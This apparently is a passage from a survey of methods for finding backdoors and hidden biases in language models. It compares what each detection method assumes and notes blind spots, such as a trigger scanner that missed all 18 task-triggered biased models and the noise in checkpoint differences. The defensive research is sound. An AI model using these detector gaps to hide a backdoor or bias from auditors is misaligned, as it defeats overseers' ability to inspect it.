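Some behaviours have no trigger string to reconstruct. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a released trigger scanner on 18 models whose bias appears whenever they perform a certain task. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from each one contained fragments of the biased content. An auditor reading that text might have noticed the bias.

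### What each method assumes

| Method | Earlier or clean model | Suspected behaviour | Main remaining requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution from an output | No | Yes | A dictionary atom for the trigger |
| Difference SAE or crosscoder | Yes | No | Inputs that activate the feature |
| Activation matching | Yes, but not the exact base | No | Prompts that resemble the trigger |
| Weight difference | Yes | No | A change large enough to stand out |
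| Parameter decomposition | No | No | Inputs that use the mechanism |
| Reconstruction from leaked text | No | No | Memorised training examples |

It is often reasonable to assume that defenders already suspect a particular behaviour. *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of poisoned models for testing detectors, assumes that defenders know which behaviours worry them but have neither the trigger nor the training data. The difficulty is describing the behaviour precisely enough to compute a gradient from the description, as the banana experiment showed.

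An earlier model is easy to obtain when someone has fine-tuned a public one. It is much less useful for finding a feature learned during the original training, such as the hypothetical feature for nerve agent synthesis. A checkpoint from before the model learned any chemistry would also lack thousands of harmless features, so the difference between the two models would include all of those too.
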